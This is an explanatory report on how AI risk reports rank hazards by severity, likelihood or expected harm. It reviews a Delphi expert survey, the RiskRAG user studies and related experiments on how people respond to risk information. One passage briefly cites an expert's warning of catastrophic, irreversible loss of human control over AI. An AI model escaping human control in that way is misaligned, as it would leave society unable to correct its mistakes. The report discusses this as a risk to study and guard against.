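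All five intervals in the table overlap, including those of dangerous capabilities (from 16.9%) and false information (up to 18.1%). Two risks can still differ when their intervals overlap, because it is unlikely that one average is too high by nearly the full margin while the other is too low by as much. A rough calculation from the published intervals suggests about a 99% chance that experts of this kind consider catastrophe from dangerous capabilities more likely than from false information, but only about a 55% chance that they consider it more likely than from weapons and cyberattacks. The calculation treats the two groups of raters in each comparison as separate, although some experts probably belonged to both. The data thus support ranking false information below dangerous capabilities, but don't show which of the two leading risks should be first.

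The differences in mean severity are smaller still. First and fifth place are 0.05 apart, which is how much a mean would rise if each expert moved 5 of their 100 points up one level. One expert noticed that people often shift their answers by round numbers such as 5 or 10 points, and wondered how much of this was cognitive bias. This habit could reorder the top five.

The rankings by severity and by concern also differ in who produced them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they said they knew about, and the number with relevant expertise ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For concern, all 272 experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three. Saeri and colleagues reasoned that ranking the whole list would be tiring and produce unreliable results, and that choosing three resembles the choices decision-makers face.

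Overreliance therefore ranks 20th among the 111 people who claimed expertise in it and 8th among everyone. The difference could come from the question asked, the people answering or both. Saeri and colleagues suggest that risks outside an expert's own field may seem more striking, or that experts care about things the severity scale misses. The second explanation fits overreliance well, since none of the ten areas of harm directly covers emotional dependence on AI or the loss of skills. Comparing the same specialists' answers to both questions would help show how much of the difference comes from the question.

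A top-three question also discards a lot of information. If every expert considered a risk the fourth most worrying, it would get no votes and come last. Only just over a quarter of the experts chose the leading risk, weapons and cyberattacks. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so the experts agreed to some extent but were far from a consensus.

### Expert belief and real frequencies

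Saeri and colleagues write that their probabilities "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. To check this, researchers need many past forecasts with known outcomes. The experts in the study had no such record, and there is no history of AI catastrophes to compare their answers with.

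The figures might also be too high, because people who worry about AI risks may be more willing to answer a survey about them, and experts may be especially worried about their own field. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good track records did. None of this proves that the panel was wrong. Saeri and colleagues chose its members because they knew more about the 24 risks than general forecasters would.

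Forecasts of AI catastrophe are hard to compare because their definitions differ. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them required 800 million deaths for an event to count. The probability of a "catastrophe" can therefore depend heavily on how severe an event must be to qualify. A report that ranks hazards by the probability of catastrophe should state that threshold next to the ranking.

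The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. These figures shouldn't be added together, as MIT Sloan notes, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon would fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Competitive dynamics is more a cause of other harms than a separate harm, so a list that ranks it alongside its effects may count the same harm twice. One expert raised their scores for it after deciding that quite severe scenarios could start with companies cutting corners on safety.

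In the press release, Neil Thompson, who co-wrote the study, says that people would consider risks this high intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. That comparison is a strong reason to investigate the risks further. But engineers in those industries can base many of their estimates on component tests and accident records, so a 10% estimate from them is based on a different kind of evidence than a 10% estimate from this panel.

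### The case for severity first

The main argument for putting severity first is that some losses are permanent. The United Nations' guide for companies, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), calls severity "the predominant factor" in human rights risk, though it says probability may help to set priorities in some circumstances. It judges severity by how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anything can restore the victims to their earlier situation. The rule behind this advice, Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 24*, tells companies that cannot address every impact at once to start with those that are most severe or that would become impossible to remedy if the company waited.

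Expected harm leaves out this difference because it is an average, in which good years can make up for bad ones. Suppose the employer with the hiring assistant would go bankrupt if it lost more than 20,000 units in a year. If biased rejections, a data leak and invented details all happened in the same year, the losses would total 6,500 units and the employer would survive. A network shutdown would bankrupt it. The shutdown has a lower expected harm than the data leak, but the employer would have no later years in which to make up the loss.

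People make a similar argument about AI and humanity as a whole. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the AI researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". If society permanently lost control of AI, it could not learn from the mistake and try again, as it can after a data leak.

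The other argument is that estimates of very small probabilities are unreliable. The estimate for the network shutdown, 0.25% a year, amounts to one shutdown in 400 years, and no employer has records that long. Data from other companies might help less than expected. The chance that 100 similar employers would all get through a year without a shutdown is 78% if the estimate is right and about 98% if the true probability is ten times lower, so such a year would be weak evidence for either figure. The risk team can estimate severity more directly, by adding up wages, lost orders and repairs. Ranking by severity would therefore use the better-known quantity, though this argument is weaker for AI catastrophes, whose severity is also uncertain.

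Even authors who rank risks by severity have to judge likelihood. They can always imagine a worse event, so without some minimum probability the most far-fetched hazard would top every list. The UK's risk register avoids this by excluding highly unlikely versions of each event, which requires a judgement about likelihood.

A pure severity ranking also doesn't reflect efforts to make a hazard less likely. If the employer disconnected the assistant from the rest of its network and cut the probability of a shutdown to one in a million, the expected harm would fall from 200 to 0.08. The shutdown would still rank first by severity, and a reader who paid little attention to probabilities would see no improvement. Excluding hazards below a minimum probability would solve this, but whether the shutdown appeared on the list at all would then depend on an unreliable estimate.

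Severity also depends on whose losses count. The United Nations guide deals with risks to people, which it separates from risks to the company. Rejected applicants bear most of the harm from a biased hiring assistant, so an employer that counted only its own losses could rate biased rejections well below 200 units. One expert in the Delphi study argued that a bank with a biased AI system is highly vulnerable, but the person who doesn't get the loan is even more vulnerable.

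Other guidance gives likelihood a larger role. In its guidance on responsible AI, the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, tells companies to prioritise the most significant risks based on both severity and likelihood. According to Saeri and colleagues, the international risk management standard ISO 31000 recommends weighting impact by likelihood. All of this guidance, including NIST's and the UN's, is mainly about which risks to work on first, and a report need not present risks in that order.

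### The case for likelihood first

Supporters of ranking by likelihood can point to people whom AI is already harming. One expert in the Delphi study chose unequal performance across groups as a top concern because biased systems already influence court decisions, organ allocation and medical triage. The expert also chose misinformation risks, and argued that none of these depended on "speculative breakthroughs". PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* presented the study as a reason to pay less attention to science-fiction scenarios and more to slow, structural harms. Readers who see a rare catastrophe at the top of a list could conclude that AI risk is only about the future.

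Putting likely risks first may also make the report more credible. Within a few months, the employer could check whether the assistant had produced biased rejections and invented details. If it had, staff would have a reason to trust the rest of the report. They could not check a 0.25% estimate for a shutdown in the same way, because a year without one would be likely even if the true figure were several times higher. Some might start to ignore a report that opens with a disaster every year when nothing happens. This argument is plausible, but the Delphi study can't confirm it, because it surveyed experts about risks and did not test how readers respond to a list.

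Common hazards are also often easier to act on. The employer could audit a sample of rejected applications this month, change the system and audit another sample to see whether the bias had fallen. But the employer would need centuries of its own records to show that a new firewall had halved the chance of a shutdown. Saeri and colleagues note that decision-makers may want to focus on risks that are both serious and possible to reduce, but they did not ask how easy each risk would be to reduce. Their ranking therefore reflects perceived danger and may be a poor guide to where additional spending would do the most good.

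The best argument against ranking by likelihood is that frequency is a poor measure of importance. The likelihood ranking puts invented details first, although they have by far the lowest expected harm of the four hazards. One problem is that a yearly probability can't go above 1, so a harm that happens once a year and one that happens a thousand times a year both score near the maximum. Over ten years, biased rejections and invented details would both be practically certain, so likelihood could no longer separate them, even though one biased rejection does four times as much harm as one case of invented details. Counting events per year would fix this, but the ranking would still have to account for how bad each event was, which leads back to expected harm.

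Frequent harms may also get attention without a report, because customers complain and regulators investigate. One expert left some highly probable risks, such as privacy breaches, out of the top three, reasoning that rules and technical safeguards would probably reduce them fairly soon, and chose risks that seemed harder to prevent and possibly irreversible. Rare hazards are not always hard to act on. The employer can keep backups offline without knowing whether the chance of a shutdown is 0.25% or 2.5%.

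The two cases overlap. The expert who left out privacy breaches included overreliance on AI, describing it as a gradual, self-reinforcing change that is extremely difficult to reverse. If that is right, a common harm that seems mild today can also be irreversible, and an author who treats only sudden disasters as irreversible would miss it.

Ranking by likelihood seems more useful for people who run a system day to day, since they need to know what they will probably encounter and can measure whether a fix works. Severity matters more when someone is deciding whether to deploy the system at all, especially if one failure could make later corrections impossible.

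### Expected harm when probabilities are uncertain

Expected harm can serve as a compromise because it combines severity and likelihood, but a rare hazard's probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Saeri and colleagues describe their results as broadly consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", or about a factor of ten.

Suppose the employer can accurately estimate the probabilities of biased rejections and invented details from its own records, but its estimates for the data leak and the network shutdown could be off by up to a factor of ten in either direction.

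| Hazard | Lowest expected harm | Central estimate | Highest expected harm | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Biased rejections | 180 | 180 | 180 | 1st to 3rd |
| B. Data leak | 25 | 250 | 2,500 | 1st to 4th |
| C. Invented details | 49.5 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 2nd to 4th |
| D. Network shutdown | 20 | 200 | 2,000 | 1st to 4th |

The employer can be sure only that biased rejections have a higher expected harm than invented details. That leaves 12 of the 24 possible orders for the four hazards. If the employer printed the central estimates as a numbered list, it would be choosing one of those 12 without telling readers that the other 11 were possible.

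The risk team could average over the uncertainty. Suppose it considers the probability of a shutdown equally likely to be a tenth of the estimate, the estimate itself or ten times the estimate. The expected harms would be 20, 200 and 2,000, which average 740. The shutdown would then come first, even though only one of the three values exceeds the data leak's central estimate of 250. If the team treated the data leak the same way, the leak's average would be 925 and it would return to first place. The order would thus depend on which hazard the team considered more uncertain.

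Averaging also gives most of the influence to the highest estimate. About 90% of the 740 comes from the assumption that the shutdown could be ten times as likely as the team first thought. That might be a sensible precaution, but the ranking then mostly reflects the part of the range with the least evidence. Two honest analysts with the same central estimate could publish different lists because they disagree about the upper limit.

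Ranking by expected harm works better when the gaps between hazards are larger than the uncertainty. A fifth hazard with an expected harm of 10,000 and a well-known probability would stay first in every case above. The calculation can also show which estimates matter. The shutdown overtakes the data leak at a probability of about 0.31%, so the employer can ask security experts whether the true figure is likely to be above or below that, which is easier to answer than what the exact number is.

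When the gaps are small, the employer could present biased rejections, the data leak and the shutdown as an unranked group, with the range for each. Invented details would go below them, with a note that this position is less certain than it looks. The employer should also mention that only the shutdown could bankrupt the company, because the table's averages and ranges don't show this.

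## RiskRAG: an experiment comparing prioritised reports with ordinary model cards

An author can defend several orders for the same hazards, but the choice matters less if readers ignore the order. Research on RiskRAG, software that drafts risk reports for AI models, comes closest to testing whether they do. Rao and colleagues ran two studies in which people worked with both a RiskRAG report and an ordinary model card. Most participants preferred the RiskRAG report, and developers and designers explained their decisions better after reading it. There is much less evidence that it changed their decisions. The studies also can't isolate the effect of ranking, because the two kinds of report differed in many other ways.

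### What developers asked for

Rao and colleagues first drew two design requirements from eight papers on AI documentation: a report should cover different types of risk and state the model's intended uses. The demand for prioritisation came later, from interviews with 16 developers, half from industry and half from universities.

In each 40-minute session, a developer first discussed the card of a model they had used recently. They then considered whether to use a language model in a chatbot that would answer questions about job applicants' CVs and help filter them, and suggested changes to a draft risk report. The researchers revised the draft after each of five rounds of interviews. Besides prioritisation, developers wanted concrete examples of uses, risks linked to those uses, advice on mitigation and a clearer structure. One said few people would read a whole section of text, and suggested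 bullet points or a diagram with the details below.

According to Rao and colleagues, the developers wanted the risks ordered by impact and by how important they were to address. That sounds closer to severity than to likelihood. The interviews show what the developers think would help them, but the developers might be wrong. Participants also suggested other participants, so the group may have had similar habits and opinions.

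### How RiskRAG builds a report

The "RAG" in the name stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and gives the results to a language model as material for its answer. RiskRAG searches the 2,672 model cards with distinct risk text and 649 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms and serious failures involving AI. It builds a report in five steps:

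1. The software takes a description of the new model and finds the ten most similar model cards and the ten most similar incidents.
2. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, extracts risks from this material and rewrites them in a standard form, such as "undermines user trust by providing inappropriate suggestions". It drops or adapts risks that don't fit the new model and sorts the rest by type.
3. A second tool, ExploreGen, proposes possible uses of the model and sorts them by how likely they are. RiskRAG keeps the top four and matches each risk to the uses it could affect.
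4. GPT-4o extracts mitigations from the model cards and matches them to the risks.
5. The software ranks the risks.

Rao and colleagues tested RiskRAG's search by comparing its results with the risks listed in popular, carefully written model cards. With the settings they chose, RiskRAG found about 75% of the listed risks, but only 20% of the risks it found were on the original cards. When the researchers checked ten popular models by hand, they found that some of the extra risks were probably real ones the cards had missed. Others were mistakes. For example, RiskRAG listed creating misleading images as a risk of a model that could only describe images. The researchers expect developers to correct such errors before publishing a report.

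### What the priority rule measures

RiskRAG ranks the disclosure of sensitive personal data above bias inherited from training data, because the disclosure risk came from a real incident. A risk also ranks higher if it affects more of the four example uses, on the reasoning that it could then have a greater impact.

The number of uses a risk affects measures how widely it applies, not how severe it is. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to summarise patient records, write letters, answer staff questions and plan shifts. Clumsy sentences could affect all four uses, while a missed allergy might affect only the summaries. The clumsy sentences would rank first unless a past incident had raised the priority of the missed allergy.

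The number of uses a risk affects doesn't measure its likelihood either. ExploreGen accounts for how likely a use is, but not how likely that use is to cause harm. An error would count as affecting one use whether it appeared in half of all summaries or in one in 1,000.

An incident shows that a harm is possible, but estimating its likelihood would also require data on how often people used similar systems without harm, which a database of failures doesn't contain. Many incident records don't name the AI model involved, so RiskRAG links them to models that perform the same kind of task. The rule also ignores how bad the incident was, so a case in the database about an inappropriately altered photo of a conference speaker could raise a risk's priority just as a death could.

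This rule puts new hazards at a disadvantage. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, describe software that drafts risk cards from published evidence, and note that a risk that has never occurred may still be the most important one to flag. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that if some kinds of incident are over-represented in the database, RiskRAG will give them too much attention. The model cards also have gaps. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, found that developers focused on technical issues such as bias and paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, although these are common harms.

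The rule also produces many ties, because four uses, with or without an incident, give only eight combinations. RiskRAG listed 19 to 25 risks for each of four little-known models, so some risks must have tied. Three of the researchers rated the prioritisation in these four reports at an average of only 3.17 out of 5.

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a similar tool that gives each risk separate ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which RiskRAG leaves out. Users can adjust these ratings. But the tool orders past incidents by how relevant they are to the user's product, so the first incident listed may not be the most harmful or the most likely to happen again.

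### The first study: 50 developers

The first study involved 50 developers, all men under 40 living in the United States. Each wrote two emails to a manager asking for permission to use a language model in hiring, one after reading the risk-related sections of the model's original card and the other after reading a RiskRAG report about a different model.

All participants had to argue that the company should use the model, while being candid about its risks. The study therefore couldn't show whether either report made developers less willing to use a model.

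Of the 50 developers, 37 (74%) preferred the RiskRAG report. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated it higher than the ordinary card for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce risks (4.08 against 3.08). The differences in ease of understanding and relevance to the task were smaller and not statistically significant.

The developers also rated RiskRAG higher for prioritising risks effectively (p < 0.05). If the two reports were equally good, a difference at least that large would appear by chance less than 5% of the time. But the researchers made eight comparisons, which made it more likely that at least one would produce such a result by chance. A strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.006. The results for range of risks and mitigation meet that threshold, but the result for prioritisation doesn't.

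Even a firmer result would show only that developers thought the prioritisation was effective. Readers can like a ranking because it makes the top risk easy to find, without checking whether that risk belongs at the top. The study included no question about which risk was the most severe or the most likely, so its results can't show whether developers understood the priorities better.

### The second study: choosing between two models

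The second study more closely resembled a real decision. In it, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals each chose an AI model for two tasks: describing photos for a media organisation's website and producing subtitles for broadcasts.

For each task, participants read descriptions of two models, chose one, explained their choice and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then read about a real AI failure. In the photo task, a system had labelled a Black couple as "gorillas", and in the subtitle task, a system had invented violent language during pauses in speech. Participants also received risk information about both models, as RiskRAG reports in one task and ordinary model cards in the other. Finally, they could change their choice, and they explained it and rated their confidence again. The researchers randomised which report came first and which task it went with.

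| Result | Developers (38) | Designers (40) | Media professionals (37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better explanations with RiskRAG | Yes | Yes | No significant difference |
| Lower confidence after reading | Yes | No significant change | Yes |
| Larger fall in confidence with RiskRAG | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Changed their choice with RiskRAG | 31 (82%) | 28 (70%) | 27 (73%) |
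| Changed their choice with ordinary cards | 29 (76%) | 25 (62%) | At least 27 |
| Preferred the RiskRAG report | 22 (58%) | 25 (63%) | 26 (70%) |

The clearest benefit was in the written explanations. Three of the researchers counted the risks and mitigations in each explanation and rated its reasoning from 1 to 5, and their scores agreed closely. With RiskRAG, developers named more risks (p = 0.041) and more mitigations (p = 0.021), and reasoned better (p = 0.011). Designers named more risks (p = 0.016) and reasoned better (p = 0.001). Of the nine comparisons across the three groups, only designers' reasoning passes a strict correction for multiple comparisons. But chance would rarely produce five results below 0.05 that all favour the same report, so the improvement is probably real.

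The improvement is harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues treat the number of risks as a sign that participants understood the report. But RiskRAG lists mitigations next to the risks, so participants could raise two of the three scores by copying. Copying would help less with the reasoning rating, although the top score required strong mitigation strategies as well as a good argument. The scorers could also have guessed which report some participants had read, for example if an explanation mentioned features only RiskRAG has.

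### Did people decide more carefully?

Rao and colleagues conclude that RiskRAG encouraged "more careful and deliberative decision-making". They base this partly on the fall in confidence, which they say was larger with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards. To support that comparison, they need to show an interaction, meaning that the change in confidence from before to after reading differed between the two reports. If average confidence fell from 4.2 to 3.8 with RiskRAG and from 4.2 to 4.0 with ordinary cards, they would test whether chance could explain the extra fall of 0.2.

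Confidence fell in two of the three groups, but the data do not show that RiskRAG made it fall further than ordinary model cards did. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two report types. The test statistics for the interaction were 0.59 for developers, 1.06 for designers and 2.03 for media professionals, and a significant result would need about 4.1.

RiskRAG might still have had an effect that the study was too small to detect. The researchers planned for an effect size that they called medium but that is usually considered large. With 38 people, a study like this has about an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of nearly half a standard deviation, and could easily miss a smaller one.

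The fall in confidence is harder to interpret because everyone read about a real failure between the two ratings, which might have made them less sure of their choice whichever report they read. Reading about the failure might also have hidden a benefit of RiskRAG by giving readers of ordinary cards the kind of concrete example that RiskRAG supplies. The researchers would have needed another group that read about the failure but received no risk report.

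It is also unclear whether lower confidence is good. Tang and colleagues asked 21 people to draft a plan for assessing an AI product's risks, then revise it after using their tool. Participants became more confident in their plans, which the team reported as one sign that the tool supported decisions. But the study had no comparison group, and people may simply feel more confident about a second draft. Tang's team treated higher confidence as a benefit, while the RiskRAG team treated lower confidence as a sign of care. Neither could check whether changes in confidence matched the quality of the decisions.

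The changes of choice are also inconclusive. Two more developers and three more designers changed their minds with RiskRAG than with ordinary cards, while media professionals changed no more often. Each person used both reports, so only those who switched with one but not the other can reveal a difference. In the case most favourable to RiskRAG, exactly two developers switched only with RiskRAG and none only with ordinary cards. Chance would produce a result that one-sided half the time, just as two tossed coins land the same way half the time. For the three designers, it would do so a quarter of the time.

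Most participants changed their choice, whichever report they read. The incident, the invitation to reconsider or the mere presence of risk information may have caused most of these changes. The researchers chose models with comparable strengths and risks so that neither was the right answer. This made it easier to study how people reasoned, but a change of choice can't be counted as an improvement or a mistake.

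The time people took to decide did not differ significantly between RiskRAG and the ordinary model cards. If they had deliberated more with RiskRAG, they might have taken longer, but a clearer report could also have saved them time.

The participants' comments are better evidence of caution. After reading a RiskRAG report, one designer planned to proceed cautiously because of the ethical and reputational risks. A developer wanted to train the teams who would work with the model, and a media professional called for thorough bias testing. Rao and colleagues did not find such detailed deliberation in the explanations people wrote after reading ordinary cards. These comments suggest that RiskRAG led some people to think about safeguards, though they did not have to pay for any in the study.

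Participants also had to choose one of the two models, even if they thought neither was safe enough. Rao and colleagues suggest that RiskRAG could help people decide against unsuitable models, but their study did not measure whether people would use a model at all, which hospital managers often have to decide.

### Why the effect of ranking is still unknown

A RiskRAG report differed from an ordinary model card in more than its ranking. It listed different risks, described them in standard wording, and sorted them by type. It also linked them to example uses and mitigations, and summarised them in a chart that participants called a heatmap. Any of these features could have improved the explanations.

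Some participants who preferred RiskRAG said the heatmap helped them find important risks quickly, while others liked the detail or the simple language. However, one developer described the heatmap as "a bit of a struggle" at first. People who preferred ordinary cards often liked the fuller explanations or the familiar format. One designer suggested combining the heatmap with text.

The first study suggests that content may have mattered more than ranking. The evidence that RiskRAG covered more risks and offered clearer mitigations was considerably stronger than the evidence that it prioritised risks better. But this evidence came from developers' opinions of the reports, and readers don't always know what influenced them.

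In both studies, the researchers deliberately chose models whose original cards had fairly detailed risk sections. This made the comparison fairer. RiskRAG might have a larger advantage over a typical card, which doesn't discuss risks at all, but some of that advantage would come simply from telling readers about risks. The studies are therefore more useful to a company considering the whole RiskRAG format than to one deciding whether to reorder an existing report.

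Rao and colleagues discuss several other limitations. They tested each participant only once, in a controlled setting, so they don't know whether the benefits would last or appear in real work. They used fixed PDF reports and expect an interactive version to work better. Even with incident data, RiskRAG may miss harms to society that take a long time to appear. They also could not recruit enough specialists to check on a large scale whether the risks were relevant, so they rated the reports for eight models themselves and gave an average of 4.75 out of 5.

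### An experiment that would isolate ranking

To isolate the effect of ranking, researchers would have to give all readers the same hazards, in the same words and with the same mitigations, and change only the signs of priority. For example, they could ask hospital managers to read about an AI system with twelve hazards, and randomly give each manager one of four versions of the report:

| | Without grades | With grades |
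|---|---|---|
| Random order | Plain list | Grades only |
| Highest expected harm first | Order only | Order and grades |

In the random-order versions, software would shuffle the hazards for each reader, so that no hazard would usually come first. The grades would be words such as "critical" in ordinary black type, because colour could have its own effect. With these four groups, the researchers could measure the effects of order and grades separately and test whether the two work better together.

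The ranking would need a clear criterion. The researchers could invent a probability and an amount of harm for each hazard, with gaps in expected harm large enough that nobody could reasonably dispute the order. In a later experiment, they could compare this order with rankings by severity and by likelihood.

The decision would also need a right answer. Half the managers could read about a system whose benefits clearly outweighed its expected harm, and half about one that no hospital should use without a second check on each summary. Managers could approve the system, approve it with specific safeguards or refuse it. A format that only made managers more cautious would improve decisions about the dangerous system but worsen decisions about the good one, while a better format would help managers tell the two apart.

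Each manager should read only one version. Nobody should read about an incident first, unless the researchers give the incident account to a random half of each group. Managers should also rate their confidence, so the researchers can see whether a format lowered confidence mainly among people who were about to make a mistake, which would be useful, or among everyone.

A fifth group could read a report that ranked minor hazards as the most important. If this group made worse decisions, managers would be relying on the ranking more than on the descriptions. A rule like RiskRAG's could then do harm whenever it ranked a trivial hazard first. The researchers would have to tell these managers afterwards that the ranking was wrong.

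Such an experiment would need far more people than the RiskRAG studies. If putting hazards in order raised the share of correct decisions from 50% to 60%, researchers would need about 780 managers across the four main groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. To detect a difference between 76% and 82%, they would need more than 1,400. Few researchers could recruit that many hospital managers, so a team might start with members of the public and then repeat the most promising comparison with managers.

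## Other experiments on how people respond to AI risk information

Nobody appears to have tested how readers respond to an AI report when only the order and grades of the hazards change. But researchers have tested shorter reports, warning cards, risk ratings and alarming headlines, and have asked people whether they would accept a risky AI system. In some of these studies, risk information changed how much people trusted AI or how well they argued about it. We have much less evidence about how it affects judgements on whether to deploy AI, and none of the studies isolated the effect of ranking.

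### A short card instead of a full report

*Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) compared a short card with a longer, full report on the same AI system. Both covered the system's purpose, benefits, risks and mitigations, the data it collects and where to complain. On the card, a coloured bar showed the system's risk level under the EU's AI Act.

The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race. Each person read about two supermarket systems, a checkout that recognises customers' faces and a car-park camera that reads number plates. They used the card for one system and the report for the other, and wrote an email about each. Developers and compliance experts advised an ethics committee for or against the system. Members of the public either asked the supermarket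 to remove it or thanked the supermarket for installing it.

| Result | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time with the card | 6 min 5 s | 7 min 24 s | 5 min 26 s |
| Average time with the report | 7 min 40 s | 9 min 55 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Email quality with the card (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.59 | 2.92 |
| Email quality with the report (1 to 5) | 2.17 | 2.31 | 1.91 |
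| Preferred the card | 58% | 58% | 70% |

The gain in quality is large, and the two researchers who scored the emails did not know which format each writer had used. Part of the gain could come from copying, as with RiskRAG. But copying more arguments probably doesn't explain all of it, because compliance experts made only slightly more arguments with the card (3.26 on average, against 2.95 without it), while their quality score rose by 1.28 points.

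The scores are weak evidence of whether people knew which risks mattered most. The scoring guide mentions prioritising risks only in its criteria for a 4 or 5, and no group's average reached 4.

Participants were free to support or oppose each system, so the experiment could have shown whether the format affects judgements about deployment. Bogucka and colleagues classed the emails as recommendations, rejections or unclear, but they do not report how many of each came from card readers and report readers. They found that emails for and against a system were about equally good, and that people who rejected a system were less likely than people who recommended one to prefer the card (p = 0.018), perhaps because people want more detail before they oppose something. The card also puts benefits above risks, which might encourage approval. Comparing the share of recommendations in each format would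 be a simple way to check this.

The study did not test ranking either. The card grouped risks by type, such as technical failures and effects on society. Bogucka and colleagues revised the card after the study, and the final version includes severity ratings that participants apparently never saw. Some readers wanted more guidance of this kind. One member of the public wanted a rating with an explanation for each category, and a developer complained that the full report "didn't advise in any direction".

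A short format also has drawbacks. Some participants found the card too simple for a complex decision, and one developer suspected it left something out. Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people without AI expertise found a short model card easier to understand than a long one but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy.

### Warning cards, trust and confidence

Chatbots often display a single line warning that AI can make mistakes. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether more detailed warnings would change how 500 US adults viewed chatbots as a source of health information. A control group of 116 people saw only the usual line. The other 384 worked through a set of cards, each of which explained one risk, gave an example of a bad answer to a health question and described what was wrong with it. The researchers randomly assigned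 each person to one of four versions:

- general risks of chatbots
- risks specific to health
- general risks, after cards on how chatbots work
- risks specific to health, after cards on how chatbots work

The cards on how chatbots work explained, for example, that a chatbot generates text from probabilities and that its sources are hard to trace. All participants then went through the same five scripted chats, on diabetes, depression, loneliness, arthritis and healthy eating, before answering questions about trust.

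Trust averaged 2.73 out of 5 among people who saw risk cards and 3.13 in the control group, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The health-specific cards lowered trust by 0.26 standard deviations more than the general ones (p = 0.021). Explaining how chatbots work may have lowered it a little further, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.071).

Even the general cards used health examples, so adding a relevant example to a general risk may not be enough. But the two sets of cards came from different published lists and named different risks, which could also explain the result. The result suggests that a hospital manager might respond more strongly to a report on the hazards of patient summaries than to a general list. It is evidence about which hazards to include, but not about how to order them.

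The cards did not make people more confident about when to use a chatbot. Confidence averaged 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 without them. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 0.35 standard deviations to a rise of 0.07, so a useful average increase is very unlikely. People rated their general ability to decide when to use a chatbot, which is a looser measure than confidence in a particular choice.

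In the control group, participants who did worst on a two-question test of AI knowledge trusted chatbots most and were most confident about when to use them. Confidence was higher with the cards only among people who did well on the test. Zhou and colleagues had not planned their main hypotheses around this difference, but the result (p = 0.001) would remain significant after a strict correction for the ten comparisons of this kind that they report. Detailed risk information may be most useful to readers who already know enough to interpret it.

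Lower trust is not necessarily an improvement, and Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people relied on chatbots at the right times. In written comments, one participant concluded that AI could not be trusted. Many said they would be careful and check important information, but they rarely said what they would check or how.

Zhou and colleagues mostly compared giving participants a lot of risk information with giving them almost none. Participants rated the importance of each card themselves. The experiment did not test the effect of card order, and the cards did not mark any risk as more serious than the others.

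### Risk ratings and people's own priorities

RiskLens gives readers ratings of likelihood, harmfulness and urgency. Tang and colleagues asked 21 participants whether using it had improved how they set priorities. The participants were graduate students and researchers who had used AI, not professional risk managers.

The participants reported a modest effect on their priorities. Their average score for improvement in prioritising risks was 3.52 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for both considering a broader range of risks and relying more on evidence. With so few participants, the true average prioritisation score for similar people could plausibly be anywhere from 3.1 to 4.0. Two participants said the ratings helped them prioritise, and one of them went from a plain list of risks to a plan with a separate step for setting priorities.

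Others seem to have found the evidence more useful than the ratings. One participant started with "a gut feeling" and then used the incident descriptions and sources to justify a rating. Another decided to adjust some scores after seeing that similar failures had happened. When participants chose the most helpful combination of features, seven picked the example scenarios and suggested mitigations without the ratings, and six picked all the features.

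RiskLens recorded the changes people made to its ratings, but Tang and colleagues do not report how often people changed them or in which direction. Those figures would help show whether participants thought about the ratings or simply accepted them. Because everyone saw the ratings, the incidents and the scenarios, the study also can't show which of these changed anyone's priorities.

### Do catastrophic risks distract from present harms?

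A report that ranks by severity might draw attention away from harms that are already happening. Critics have made a similar complaint about public debate on AI, and researchers call this complaint the distraction hypothesis. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that called for less talk of a future AI doomsday and more of present risks. The editorial argued that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival) were not constructive.

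Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the hypothesis in three experiments with 10,800 people. They registered their hypotheses beforehand. The first experiment had 3,000 participants from the US, the second had 1,500 from the US and 1,500 from the UK, and the third had 4,800 from the US.

Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five headlines with short introductions. Depending on the participant's group, all five were about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

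Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The likelihood and impact questions correspond closely to likelihood and severity in a risk report. The table shows how existential headlines changed people's ratings of immediate harms. The p-values are adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

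| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 5) | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Could AI cause them? (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

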